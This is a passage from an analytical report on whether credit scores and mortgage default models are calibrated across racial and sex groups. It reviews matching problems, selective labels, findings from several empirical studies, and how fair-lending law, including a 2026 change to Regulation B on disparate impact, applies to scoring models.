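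Matching loses many records. Elzayn and colleagues matched 39 million loans to McDash payment records, or 18% of the applications they started with. The 18% is not a match rate, because the applications include refused and withdrawn ones and run to 2023, while the matched loans end in 2021. McDash also covers only the servicers that contribute to it. A match rate would divide the matched loans by the loans that could have had a match, and an auditor should calculate it separately for each group.

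Losing loans unevenly in matching can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose 60% of group B's loans are matched and 6% of those default, while 10% of the unmatched loans default. The group's true default rate is 7.6%. A model that predicts 7.6% for every loan in the group is right on average, but it will seem to overstate the group's risk by 1.6 percentage points if it is checked only on the matched loans.

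Wrong matches cause a different error by mixing the groups, which tends to make them look more alike than they are. If the true default rates are 3% in group A and 8% in group B, and a tenth of the loans labeled group B really belong to group A, group B's measured rate will be 7.5%. Loosening the matching rules keeps more loans but produces more wrong matches.

### What refused applicants would have done

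Even a perfect match adds repayment records only for people who got loans. This is the selective labels problem, and simple arithmetic shows how much uncertainty it leaves. The default rate if a lender had approved everyone is

P(default) = P(approved) × P(default | approved) + P(refused) × P(default | refused).

The data don't show what share of refused applicants would have defaulted, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 18 of them default. If none of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, the default rate for all applicants is 18 in 1,000, or 1.8%. If all of them would have, it is 418 in 1,000, or 41.8%. The gap between these bounds always equals the share of applicants refused, here 40 percentage points, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

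The bounds on the true default rate are much tighter for safe applicants. If a lender approves 980 of 1,000 people with a predicted risk of 2%, and 20 default, the true rate for all 1,000 is between 2% and 4%. If it approves only 300 of 1,000 people with a predicted risk of 8%, and 21 default, the true rate is between 2.1% and 72.1%. An auditor can therefore check calibration well for applicants whom almost every lender would accept, but poorly for those near the cut-off, where an error is most likely to change the decision.

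Selective labels can also create a false difference between groups. Suppose that at one score, half the applicants in each group have a 3% risk and half have a 7% risk, so the score's prediction of 5% is right for both groups. The lender can tell the halves apart by their savings, and it approves everyone in group A but only the safer half of group B. Group A's borrowers then default at 5% and group B's at 3%. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the score overstates group B's risk, when the unfairness is in the lender's decisions.

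Assumptions about the refused applicants can narrow the bounds. In the example with 600 approvals, 3% of the approved applicants defaulted. It is usually reasonable to assume that the refused applicants were at least as risky on average, which raises the lower bound from 1.8% to 3%. If they were also no more than five times as risky, at most 60 of the 400 would have defaulted, and the upper bound falls from 41.8% to 7.8%. Most of the narrowing comes from the second assumption, which is also harder to defend, so an auditor should report how the conclusion changes if the multiple is three or ten.

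More data can also narrow the bounds, with fewer assumptions. Some refused applicants borrow from another lender. If 100 of the 400 did so and 8 of them defaulted, the bounds become 2.6% and 32.6%, provided the other lender's loans had similar terms. HMDA data can't identify these people, but credit bureau records can. The bureaus also record refused applicants' other debts, which Blattner and Nelson used as a rough substitute for mortgage outcomes.

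Differences in strictness also help estimate how often denied applicants would have defaulted. Suppose a lender assigns applications at random to two underwriters. The stricter one approves 600 of every 1,000, and 18 of those loans default. The more lenient one approves 800, and 34 default. The lenient underwriter's results put the default rate for all applicants between 3.4%, if none of the 200 denied applicants would have defaulted, and 23.4%, if all of them would have. If the lenient underwriter also approves everyone the stricter one would, the additional 200 borrowers account for 16 defaults, a rate of 8%, which is direct evidence about applicants near the cut-off. A change in the rules, such as the FHA's in 2016, can provide similar evidence if the applicants before and after it are alike.

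The most reliable method is to approve a random sample of refused applicants. If the lender made loans to 100 of the 400 refused applicants and 12 defaulted, the best estimate of the overall default rate would be 6.6%, with a plausible range of about 5% to 10%. With the gains and losses used earlier, those 100 loans would cost the lender about $600,000, and some of the 12 borrowers who defaulted could lose their homes. A lender can reduce both its losses and the harm to borrowers by limiting the trial to applicants just above the cut-off, but it would then learn nothing about the riskier people it refuses.

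## What studies of real scores and loans have found

An ideal test of calibration would use the score that lenders relied on, self-reported race and sex, and a repayment record for every applicant. The most detailed recent studies each lack at least one of these. Bakker and colleagues have credit scores and self-reported race for a whole generation of Americans, but they count missed payments on every kind of bill. Elzayn and colleagues follow actual mortgages, but only the ones that lenders approved. Coots and colleagues have nearly everything a lender knew about its borrowers, but the loans were not mortgages and the lender had to guess its borrowers' race and sex.

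All three found that scores or models that ignore race understate the risk of Black borrowers. Two other sources found no such error, and one of them studied mortgage applicants.

### Delinquency at the same credit score

Bakker and colleagues took the 2016 VantageScore 4.0 scores of people born between 1978 and 1985, then checked whether each person fell 90 or more days behind on any account over the next four years. They identified race from people's own answers on census forms and surveys. The table shows the results for people with a score of 650.

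| Group | Fell 90 or more days behind by 2020 |
|---|---|
| Black | 61% |
| Hispanic | 52% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 51% |
| White | 47% |
| Asian | 39% |

At this score, Black people were about 30% more likely than White people to fall behind, and about 55% more likely than Asian people. Black people had higher delinquency rates than White people at other scores too. Among people with no late payments on their 2016 credit report, the gap was larger in percentage terms.

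VantageScore 4.0 is designed to predict delinquency over two years, and the figures cover four, so they can't show whether the score was too high or too low for any one group. They do show that groups with the same score had different risks, so no single default rate for a score of 650 could have been right for everyone. Bakker and colleagues estimate that using race in the score would widen the average gap between Black and White people from 100 points to about 130.

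Repayment at the same score differed by parents' income and by county, as well as by race. At a score of 650, 54% of people whose parents were in the bottom fifth of incomes fell behind, compared with 43% of those whose parents were in the top fifth. The gap was similar between people from the counties with the worst repayment records (55%) and those from the counties with the best (43%).

The same data can also support the complaint that the score is unfair to Black people. Among people who avoided a 90-day delinquency from 2016 to 2020, Black people had started with scores 75 points lower on average than White people. Among those who did fall behind, the gap was 39 points. The impossibility results predict this conflict, in which the score understated Black people's risk but was still lower, on average, for Black people who avoided delinquency than for White people who did.

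Bakker and colleagues found similar patterns when they counted shorter delays or unpaid debts in collection, and when they used their own prediction formula. The check with their own formula is weaker than it seems because VantageScore 4.0 was one of the formula's inputs.

For mortgage lending, the study's main weakness is the outcome it measures. In 2020, more than 36% of Black 30-year-olds had recent late payments on non-medical debts in collection, mostly phone, television and utility bills, and 24% on medical debts. The figures were 15% for credit cards, 14% for student loans, 10% for car loans and about zero for mortgages. The study's *Online Appendix* acknowledges that someone might keep paying a mortgage while falling behind on a credit card.

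Unpaid bills could in principle account for the whole gap at a score of 650. If 20 points of the 61% delinquency rate for Black people, and 6 points of the 47% rate for White people, came from those who fell behind only on phone or medical bills, the rate on everything else would be 41% for both groups. Bakker and colleagues do not report the gap at each score for mortgages alone, so their results cannot rule this out.

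### Why VantageScore found no bias

The company behind VantageScore has repeatedly reported that its scores are free of such bias. According to Bakker and colleagues, its 2022 user guide matched credit records from 2014 to 2016 to the racial makeup of zip codes and found nearly identical delinquency rates at the same score.

VantageScore's *Testing Credit Scoring Models for Statistical Bias* (2018) describes a test of this kind. The company divided VantageScore 4.0 scores into 17 bands and, within each band, compared the default rates of African American and Hispanic consumers with the rate for the whole population. Default meant being 90 or more days past due. The company had no record of anyone's race, so it used census data for each person's zip code. It found no statistically significant difference in any band, for either credit cards or first mortgages.

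Bakker and colleagues reproduced this result in their own data. When they replaced self-reported race with race inferred from zip codes, they no longer found the bias. They concluded that inferring race from zip codes was the main reason for the disagreement.

Zip codes hide differences because people of different races live in the same ones. Suppose that 60% of the people a zip-code method labels Black really are Black, as are 10% of those it labels White. Using the true delinquency rates at a score of 650, and treating everyone else as White, the measured rates would be

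- labeled Black: 0.6 × 61% + 0.4 × 47% = 55.4%
- labeled White: 0.1 × 61% + 0.9 × 47% = 48.4%.

The true gap is 14 percentage points, but the measured gap is 7. Less accurate labels would shrink the measured gap further. VantageScore also compared each group with the whole population, which includes that group, and this reduces the measured gap even more.

VantageScore's threshold for significance also made small differences hard to detect. The company used a chi-square test, in which a result normally counts as significant at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 3.84. It required 8.844, which matches the 5% level after a standard correction for 17 comparisons. In a band with 1,000 members of a group and an expected default rate of 5%, the group's rate would have to reach about 7% for the test to flag it. The correction is reasonable for judging a single band, but the corrected test can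 miss a small error that recurs in many bands.

Adding up the 17 published chi-square statistics is a rough way to look for a recurring error. Chance alone would produce a total of about 17, and would produce one above 33.4 only about 1% of the time. For Hispanic consumers, the totals are 20.5 for credit cards and 14.8 for mortgages, both consistent with chance. For African American consumers, they are 37.0 and 34.8. VantageScore's own figures therefore may indicate a difference for the people it labeled African American, although chi-square does not show whether they defaulted more or less often than others.

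The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) found that Black people fell behind on payments more often than others with similar scores, even though it relied partly on location to identify race. The report drew on the same 2003 sample of TransUnion records that Hardt and colleagues later used. It combined Social Security Administration information on individuals with the racial makeup of the places where they lived. According to Bakker and colleagues, this test followed roughly 200,000 people for 18 months. The scores still ranked people usefully, because higher scores went with lower risk in every major demographic group.

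According to the Daily Herald's account of the report, residents of mostly minority neighborhoods also did worse than their scores predicted. A difference can therefore show up even when race is measured by where people live. The Federal Reserve used census tracts, which are usually smaller than zip codes, so it grouped fewer people of different races together.

### Default rates on actual mortgages

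Elzayn and colleagues avoid the problem of phone bills by studying mortgages directly. Among the 39.3 million loans they matched to payment records, Black borrowers defaulted within two years more often than White borrowers at every credit score. The researchers show the size of the gap only in a graph.

A gap like this could have causes other than the score. The loans span 18 years, including the housing crash, and a group that borrowed more heavily just before the crash would have more defaults at any given score. Down payments also differed. On loans made since 2018, the median loan-to-value ratio was 89% for Black borrowers and 79% for White borrowers, so Black borrowers typically had less equity to draw on if they had trouble paying.

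To account for more of these differences, Elzayn and colleagues trained a machine-learning model, using boosted trees, to predict default. Its inputs included the credit score, both ratios, income, loan amount, loan type, state, mortgage insurance and whether there was a co-applicant, but not race. They built in some common-sense limits, such as that a higher credit score could never increase the predicted risk.

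The researchers trained one version on 70% of the loans from 2014 and tested it on loans from 2017. The three-year gap kept the model from using information about the economy that no lender had at the time.

The model ranked borrowers well but tended to understate risk for 2017 loans. It understated risk considerably more for Black borrowers than for White borrowers, especially at higher predicted risks, and the pattern was similar in other years. The error was about as large as with the credit score alone, even though the model also used income, down payment and the other details of the loan.

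This is the most direct evidence that mortgage default models can be miscalibrated by race, but it comes from a research model that approximates the ones lenders use. The model included credit scores but no other credit report details and no information on savings. Desktop Underwriter uses savings and detailed credit report data, so its errors could be smaller or larger.

The sample is also incomplete. McDash covers about two-thirds of the mortgage servicing market, and Elzayn and colleagues could find a unique HMDA match for only 47% to 67% of its loans in any given year. More importantly, the sample includes only approved applicants, so selective labels alone could produce a gap if lenders made more allowances for Black applicants with weak finances.

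### Applicants whom one lender approved and another refused

Elzayn and colleagues also tested whether lenders applied the same standard to each group. Because of the inframarginality problem, this requires looking at applicants close to the cut-off rather than at all borrowers. They looked for people who had sent nearly identical applications to two lenders and been approved by one and refused by the other, which suggests that they were borderline cases.

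HMDA data do not identify applicants, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm to find applications that were almost the same. They then looked for pairs in which both applications led to a loan. Those applications must have come from two different people, because nobody can take out two first mortgages on the same property. Such pairs were rare enough that the researchers estimated that more than 92% of their clusters represented a single applicant.

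Among these borderline borrowers, Black and Hispanic borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers. Black borrowers had the higher default rate in 28 of the 29 states with enough data from 2018 to 2021. But a state could be included with as few as five Black repeat applicants who had defaulted, so the results for individual states are not very reliable.

The finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that lenders held Black applicants to a stricter standard of default risk. It is consistent with at least two other explanations. Lenders may have knowingly accepted more risk from Black applicants, perhaps through programs meant to widen home ownership. Or they may have tried to apply the same cut-off to everyone but used models that underestimated Black applicants' risk. Elzayn and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. They add that lenders may also care about things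 other than default, such as other factors that affect a loan's profitability.

Differences between lenders could also produce the result. If a strict lender refuses applicants above a 6% risk of default and a lenient one refuses those above 10%, applicants approved only by the lenient lender could have any risk from 6% to 10%. Black applicants in this group might cluster near the top of that range and White applicants near the bottom. Borderline Black borrowers would then default more often than borderline White borrowers, even though each lender used accurate scores and treated everyone alike.

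### Six measures of fairness

Elzayn and colleagues applied six fairness measures to the mortgage market, including the test of borderline applicants. The table gives their main results for Black applicants compared with White applicants.

| Measure | What it compares | Result for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Denial rates | Denied more often, though the gap has narrowed since 2016 |
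| Predictive parity | Default rates of approved borrowers | 2 to 13 percentage points higher, depending on the year |
| Marginal outcome test | Default rates of borderline borrowers | Higher, suggesting a looser standard |
| Equalized odds | Approvals for repeat applicants who later repaid, and for those who defaulted | Repayers 6 points less likely to have every application approved; defaulters about equal |
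| Conditional statistical parity | Denial rates of similar applicants | Denied more often, by an amount that depends heavily on the controls |
| Representativeness | Share of approvals against share of the lowest-risk applicants | Slightly overrepresented among approvals |

Someone could accurately cite this study to argue that the market treats Black applicants unfairly, using the denial gaps and the repayers whom lenders refused, or to argue the opposite, using the borderline borrowers and the overrepresentation among approvals.

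Some of the measures also vary with how researchers calculate them. For conditional statistical parity, the largest estimate was more than six times the smallest, depending on which characteristics the researchers held constant and how flexible their model was. Using more controls generally reduced the gap, but the smaller estimates are not necessarily more accurate, because a control such as the property's county might capture a legitimate risk or conceal redlining.

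To know who would have repaid, Elzayn and colleagues had to limit their equalized odds comparison to people who applied more than once and eventually got a loan. The comparison leaves out everyone whom all lenders refused, and this group may include the people that unfair decisions hurt most.

Miscalibration can directly affect these measures. To calculate representativeness, the researchers ranked applicants by predicted risk and determined who would be approved if lenders chose the safest. When they left race out of the model, Black applicants looked safer, so more of them ranked among the safest and their apparent overrepresentation shrank. An auditor who relied on a model without race would therefore reach a different answer because of the model's error.

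Elzayn and colleagues also worked out what to expect from the six measures if every lender judged applicants only by an accurate estimate of default risk and used the same cut-off. Borderline borrowers would default equally often in each group, but approval rates among people who went on to default would generally differ between groups. In the data, borderline borrowers defaulted at different rates and those approval rates were similar, so lenders were not behaving this way. The researchers offer miscalibration of lenders' own default models as one possible explanation.

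Which states look fairest also depends on the measure. The researchers compared 40 states and found that those with larger gaps in denials tended to have results more favorable to Black applicants on the test of borderline borrowers. No state ranked among the ten best, or among the ten worst, on all six measures. A few comparisons between states do hold on every measure. For example, Missouri did worse than ten other states on all six.

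### Returns on personal loans

Coots and colleagues examined how much a lender earned from each group, mainly using data on 79,251 three-year personal loans that an online platform made in 2019. If the platform had priced each loan correctly for its risk, it should have earned about the same return from every group. A higher return from one group suggests that its members paid too much.

To calculate a group's return, the researchers combined all its loans into one stream of monthly payments. They then found the annual interest rate at which those payments were worth exactly what the platform had lent. This figure, the internal rate of return, reflects how much interest borrowers paid, how many defaulted and how soon.

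| Group | Default rate | Average interest rate (APR) | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |

The mispricing is visible even without the last column. Women defaulted less often than men but paid almost the same interest rate. Black borrowers paid about the same rate as Hispanic borrowers but defaulted more often.

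Comparing returns has an advantage over comparing default rates, which can differ between groups even when a lender treats everyone alike. Unequal returns can still have causes other than miscalibration, but the platform's higher targets for riskier loans would have pushed these gaps the other way.

The researchers considered whether Black borrowers and men were better at shopping around and accepted only the cheapest offers. To test this, they used a second dataset of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first requested. The pattern across groups stayed the same. The estimate relies on a simple formula fitted to people who took their loans, so it involves some guesswork about those who didn't.

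A lender could also earn unequal returns by charging more to people who seem willing to pay more. Coots and colleagues treat this as another kind of discrimination that the test should detect. But a lender would have to fix it differently, because its risk estimates might already be accurate.

To check whether risk estimates were the cause, the researchers tested the blind model they had built to stand in for the platform's withheld score. It was well calibrated for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men, but it clearly understated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overstated the risk of women.

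The platform's real score might not have had these errors, so the researchers looked for signs of them in its interest rates. The platform charged more for loans it considered riskier, so borrowers with the same rate should have had roughly the same estimated risk. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men. This pattern matches the reconstructed model's errors, which makes it more likely that the platform's score had them too.

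Coots and colleagues then trained an aware model, which also used estimates of each borrower's race and sex. Its predictions matched actual default rates for every group. But its AUC was 0.667, almost the same as the blind model's 0.665, so a lender comparing only AUCs would have seen no reason to prefer it.

The two models would still lead to different decisions. The aware model would approve fewer Black applicants and more women. It would also lower men's approval rate by about 0.5 percentage points and raise the rate for White, Hispanic and Asian applicants by about 1 point. Men's average interest rate would rise by 0.3 points, less than half the increase for Black borrowers.

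These figures come from a single lender whose borrowers defaulted far more often than mortgage borrowers do. The platform estimated race with BISG and sex from first names, but could not assign a race to 14.6% of borrowers or a sex to 17.0%. The loans also came due between 2019 and 2022, so the pandemic may have affected how well each group could repay.

### The contrary finding for mortgage applicants

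Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants, the group most relevant here. Bakker and colleagues report that the 2024 version of Blattner and Nelson's paper, which used variation in the supply of mortgages, found no calibration bias. The table lists that result with the others, but the outcome and measure of race it gives for Blattner and Nelson come from their 2021 version.

| Study | People | Default means | Race comes from | Risk of Black borrowers |
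|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | People with credit records, 2003 | Serious delinquency within 18 months | Government records and location | Understated |
| VantageScore | Credit card and mortgage borrowers | 90 days late | Zip code | No error found |
| Bakker and colleagues | People born 1978 to 1985 | 90 days late on any account within four years | Own report | Understated |
| Elzayn and colleagues | Approved mortgage borrowers | 90 days late on the mortgage within two years | Mortgage application | Understated |
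| Coots and colleagues | Approved personal-loan borrowers | Default on a three-year loan | Estimate (BISG) | Understated |
| Blattner and Nelson | Mortgage applicants, including refused ones | 90 days late on certain other loans within two years | Estimate (BISG) | No error found |

Bakker and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the population studied. Loan officers and mortgage companies may use additional information, or screen people in other ways, so that those who remain in the mortgage market differ less by race than the general population does. This is plausible, because mortgage applicants tend to have better credit and longer credit histories, and the errors that Bakker and colleagues found were smaller for people with longer histories. But Elzayn and colleagues found the error among people whom lenders had approved, where it should be hardest to find if screening removed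 it.

Those two results could differ because they measure different outcomes. Blattner and Nelson tracked defaults on other loans rather than mortgages, and borrowers who default on one don't always default on the other. A credit score could be equally accurate for Black and White applicants' car loans and still understate Black borrowers' risk on mortgages, where default may depend more on savings and help from relatives. This would not explain why Bakker and colleagues found a gap when they counted every kind of debt, unless phone and medical bills account for much of the gap.

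Differences in how the studies measured race fit the pattern of results better. Both studies that found no error had to infer race, which usually makes groups look more alike than they are. BISG is more accurate than zip codes alone because it also uses surnames, but it still mislabels many people. The two studies with individual reports of race, by Bakker and colleagues and by Elzayn and colleagues, found that scores understated Black borrowers' risk.

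Coots and colleagues are the exception because they found an error despite using BISG. They cite research suggesting that such estimates understate racial gaps, which would mean the true error was larger than they measured. But BISG could also overstate the gaps because it relies partly on address. People it labels Black may be more likely to live in poorer neighborhoods, whatever their race, and to default more often for that reason.

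On balance, the evidence suggests that credit scores understate the mortgage risk of Black borrowers. Bakker and colleagues cite two further studies, by Bhutta and Canner (2013) and by Bayer, Ferreira and Ross (2016), that linked HMDA data to credit records and found higher mortgage delinquency among Black borrowers than among White borrowers with similar scores. The size of the error is much less certain. The 30% difference at a score of 650 comes from debts of all kinds and should not be applied to mortgages. The mortgage studies that found a gap covered only approved loans, so the gap may reflect differences in how lenders chose borrowers as well as errors in the scores.

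Results for other groups are less consistent. Bakker and colleagues found that Hispanic people fell behind on payments somewhat more often than White people with the same score, and Asian people less often. Coots and colleagues found no noticeable error for either group, and VantageScore found none for Hispanic consumers.

The evidence that models overstate women's risk comes from outside the mortgage market. Coots and colleagues found this error in their own audit, and they cite Liu and Liang (2025), who found it in credit scores among subprime borrowers. Bakker and colleagues report that men and women have almost identical average scores, 719 for both White men and White women, but they did not test whether men and women with the same score pose the same risk. Elzayn and colleagues publish their fairness measures by sex in an online tool, but their calibration tests compare only racial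 groups.

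## What fair-lending law requires of a scoring model

No federal statute requires a mortgage score to be calibrated, either overall or within groups. The law restricts which facts about an applicant a lender may use, and it can require a lender to justify a neutral practice that harms one group more than others. A score that misstates a group's risk can therefore be legal, but lenders generally may not adjust it by race or sex, which would be the most direct correction.

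### Whom the two statutes protect

ECOA covers every kind of credit. The Fair Housing Act covers housing, including home loans.

| | ECOA | Fair Housing Act |
|---|---|---|
| Traits protected by both | Race, color, religion, national origin, sex | Race, color, religion, national origin, sex |
| Other protected traits | Marital status, age, income from public assistance, good-faith use of consumer-credit rights | Disability, families with children |
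| Agency that writes the rules | Mainly the CFPB | Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) |
| Disparate treatment | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Disparate impact | Not prohibited, according to the CFPB's 2026 rule; the Supreme Court has not decided | Prohibited, according to the Supreme Court in 2015 |

Regulation B defines discriminating against an applicant as treating that person less favorably than other applicants. This definition appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.2 Definitions* (2022), which is part of the Federal Reserve's version of Regulation B. The CFPB largely copied that version when it took over most of the Federal Reserve's role in 2011.

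According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, a lender may not discriminate against an applicant because of the race of other residents in the neighborhood where the property is located. A lender would risk breaking this rule by giving an underwriting model the neighborhood's minority share, as Agarwal and colleagues did in their experiment with language models.

The buyer of a loan can also be responsible, because a company counts as a creditor if it influences the lender's decision by indicating whether it will buy the loan. This could describe Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. But such a company is not liable for another creditor's violation unless it knew or had reasonable notice of it before becoming involved.

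### Proving disparate treatment

The simplest proof of disparate treatment is direct evidence, such as a formula that deducts points for a protected trait. Without direct evidence, courts often use three steps from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, a 1973 employment case:

1. The applicant shows that she belongs to a protected group and was qualified for the loan, and that the lender refused her while lending to others with similar qualifications.
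2. The lender gives a legitimate reason for the refusal.
3. The applicant shows that this reason is a pretext.

Not every court accepts these steps in lending cases. In *Latimore v. Citibank* (1998), the federal appeals court in Chicago declined to apply them to a claim over a refused home loan, partly because borrowers, unlike job applicants, rarely compete for a single opening.

A blind model makes disparate treatment hard to prove. If the model scored the applicant's file as it would have scored anyone else's, the lender can cite the score at the second step, and the applicant will struggle to show that it was a pretext. Under the CFPB commentary, disparate treatment could still occur where a lender combines a score with individual discretion. For example, a loan officer might overlook low scores only for White applicants.

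### Proving disparate impact

A disparate-impact claim does not require proof of intent. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with a credit score below 680, which excludes 40% of its Black applicants and 20% of its White applicants. The case would usually proceed as follows:

1. The applicant shows that the minimum score causes the gap.
2. The lender shows that the minimum serves a legitimate business need, for example because borrowers below 680 default three times as often.
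3. The applicant shows that a less discriminatory alternative, such as counting rent payments, would meet the same need.

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, which don't require proof of intent to discriminate. A Dallas nonprofit had argued that Texas awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black neighborhoods and too few in White suburbs. The Court also limited these claims. A statistical gap is not enough by itself. The plaintiff must identify a policy that causes the gap, and the defendant must have a chance to explain what valid interest the policy serves. When the case returned to the trial court, the nonprofit lost because it had not shown that a particular policy caused the disparity.

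HUD put the three steps into a rule in 2013. In 2020, it adopted a version with a special defense for predictive models. HUD gave the example of a lender that approves fewer members of a protected group. The lender could defend its model by showing that the members it approved defaulted at least as often as similar borrowers outside the group. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the 2020 rule before it took effect, and HUD restored the 2013 rule in 2023.

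The 2020 defense was a version of the outcome test, so inframarginality could have made it misleading. It would also have favored lenders whose scores understate a group's risk, because approved members of that group tend to default more often.

### The soundness standard for scoring systems

Regulation B does set a statistical standard for scoring models, but its purpose is narrow. ECOA allows a scoring system to use an applicant's age only if the system is "empirically derived" and "demonstrably and statistically sound". The Code of Federal Regulations lists four requirements:

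- The lender or developer must base the system on data comparing creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period.
- The system's purpose must be to evaluate creditworthiness in light of the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing losses.
- The developer must use accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
- The lender must periodically revalidate it and adjust it as needed to keep it predictive.

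A system that does not meet the standard counts as "judgmental". The lender may still use it, but may consider age only to assess what the regulation calls a "pertinent element of creditworthiness". A model that ignores age does not have to meet the standard, according to BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B*, a guide for bankers.

Regulation B does not specify how often a lender must revalidate. The CFPB commentary suggests calculating the delinquency rate for each score interval, or checking whether recent applicants still resemble the population used to validate the system. The first method resembles a calibration plot, but the commentary does not call for a separate plot for each group. The score in the earlier two-group example, which was calibrated overall, would pass even though its predictions were wrong for both groups.

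A lender may buy a score built from other companies' data, but it must validate the score on its own loans once it has enough of them. Collecting enough can take a small lender years. If it makes 300 mortgages a year and 3% default, each year's loans will produce about nine defaults, far too few to check each score interval, let alone each group within it.

The regulation comes closest to requiring calibration in its treatment of applicants aged 62 or older. A scoring system may not give their age a less favorable weight than the lender's experience warrants, or a less favorable weight than it gives the younger age group with the most favorable weight. Suppose that, among otherwise similar applicants, 2% of those aged 45 to 61 default and 3% of those aged 62 or older do. A model that uses age may not treat the older applicants as a 4% risk, because that would overstate their risk, or as a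 3% risk, because the younger group gets a better weight. The lender must treat the older applicants at least as well as the younger ones, which means understating their risk.

Lenders also face checks on their models from outside Regulation B. FHFA's regulation sets out how Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac must validate and approve any credit score they require. The process includes an assessment of the score and a separate business assessment. In guidance first issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency advised banks to compare their models' predictions with actual outcomes, whether or not the models use age. The guidance was not written for the many mortgage lenders that are not banks.

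### The 2026 change to Regulation B

For nearly 50 years, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to credit decisions. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in the Federal Register on April 22, deleted that statement. The new text states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies" in determining whether a lender has discriminated. The rule took effect on July 21, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

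Under the CFPB's new commentary, a neutral criterion can violate ECOA as a proxy for a protected trait only if it is "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on that trait. This would cover a lender that chose zip codes to avoid Black applicants, but probably not one whose model happened to learn a connection between zip codes and race.

The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and barred for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programs (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). These programs aim to reach people who would otherwise not get credit.

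### The argument over what ECOA means

The CFPB based its decision mainly on the wording of the statute. In 2015, the Supreme Court relied heavily on a phrase in the Fair Housing Act that makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The Court took those words to refer to an action's consequences rather than its motive. ECOA, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" a protected trait, has no such phrase.

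The Federal Reserve originally relied on congressional committee reports, including a 1976 Senate report that said courts could look at the effects of a creditor's practices. The CFPB decided that this history could not make up for the words missing from the statute. It also argued that fear of disparate-impact claims could push lenders to consider race when designing their policies and discourage them from trying new methods, including AI models that might expand access to credit.

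Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Critics' best textual argument relies on section 805 of the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgage lending. Its main prohibition, like ECOA's, forbids discrimination without mentioning effects, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB replied that the Court had barely explained this conclusion, and that ECOA has no equivalent to section 805's exemption for property appraisers, which would serve no purpose if such claims didn't exist.

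Critics also cited ECOA's provision on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how intentional a violation was. They argued that Congress must therefore have expected some violations to be unintentional. The CFPB answered that the provision could refer to different degrees of intent, such as recklessness.

Earlier court decisions do not settle whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. According to the CFPB, two federal appeals courts had accepted such claims with little analysis of the statute's text, and the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more had assumed, without deciding, that such claims were possible. The CFPB is right that ECOA lacks the phrase the Supreme Court relied on most. But section 805 is the closest comparison, and its appraiser exemption is a weak reason to read two similar bans on lending discrimination differently,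 especially since Congress added the exemption well after it passed the section.

Courts will ultimately decide whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a court could accept such a claim even while the new rule is in effect.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts over all three changes. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which represents the plaintiffs together with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second suit over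 the rule. Filing a lawsuit does not suspend a regulation, so the rule applies unless a court blocks it. The CFPB wrote the three changes to stand separately, so a court could restore disparate impact and leave the other two in place.

### What still applies to mortgages

The 2026 rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, which the CFPB does not administer. Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under that Act for race, sex and its other protected traits. But if the CFPB's reading of ECOA is right, they have no federal disparate-impact claim for age or marital status. On that reading, most applicants for unsecured personal loans, like those Coots and colleagues audited, have no such claim for any trait, because the Fair Housing Act generally doesn't cover loans unrelated to housing.

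The federal government is unlikely to bring many disparate-impact cases itself, because a 2025 executive order made it federal policy to eliminate such liability as far as possible. That policy also puts HUD's rule at risk, so a lender or auditor should check the rule's current text before relying on it. Repealing the rule would not overturn *Inclusive Communities*, which interprets the Fair Housing Act rather than the rule.

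State law may therefore matter more. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance stating that federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending, remain enforceable (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Massachusetts had already shown how a state might use such protections against a scoring model. In July 2025, its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The state alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at each applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had failed to test its models for such effects. Because the parties settled, no court ruled on these claims.

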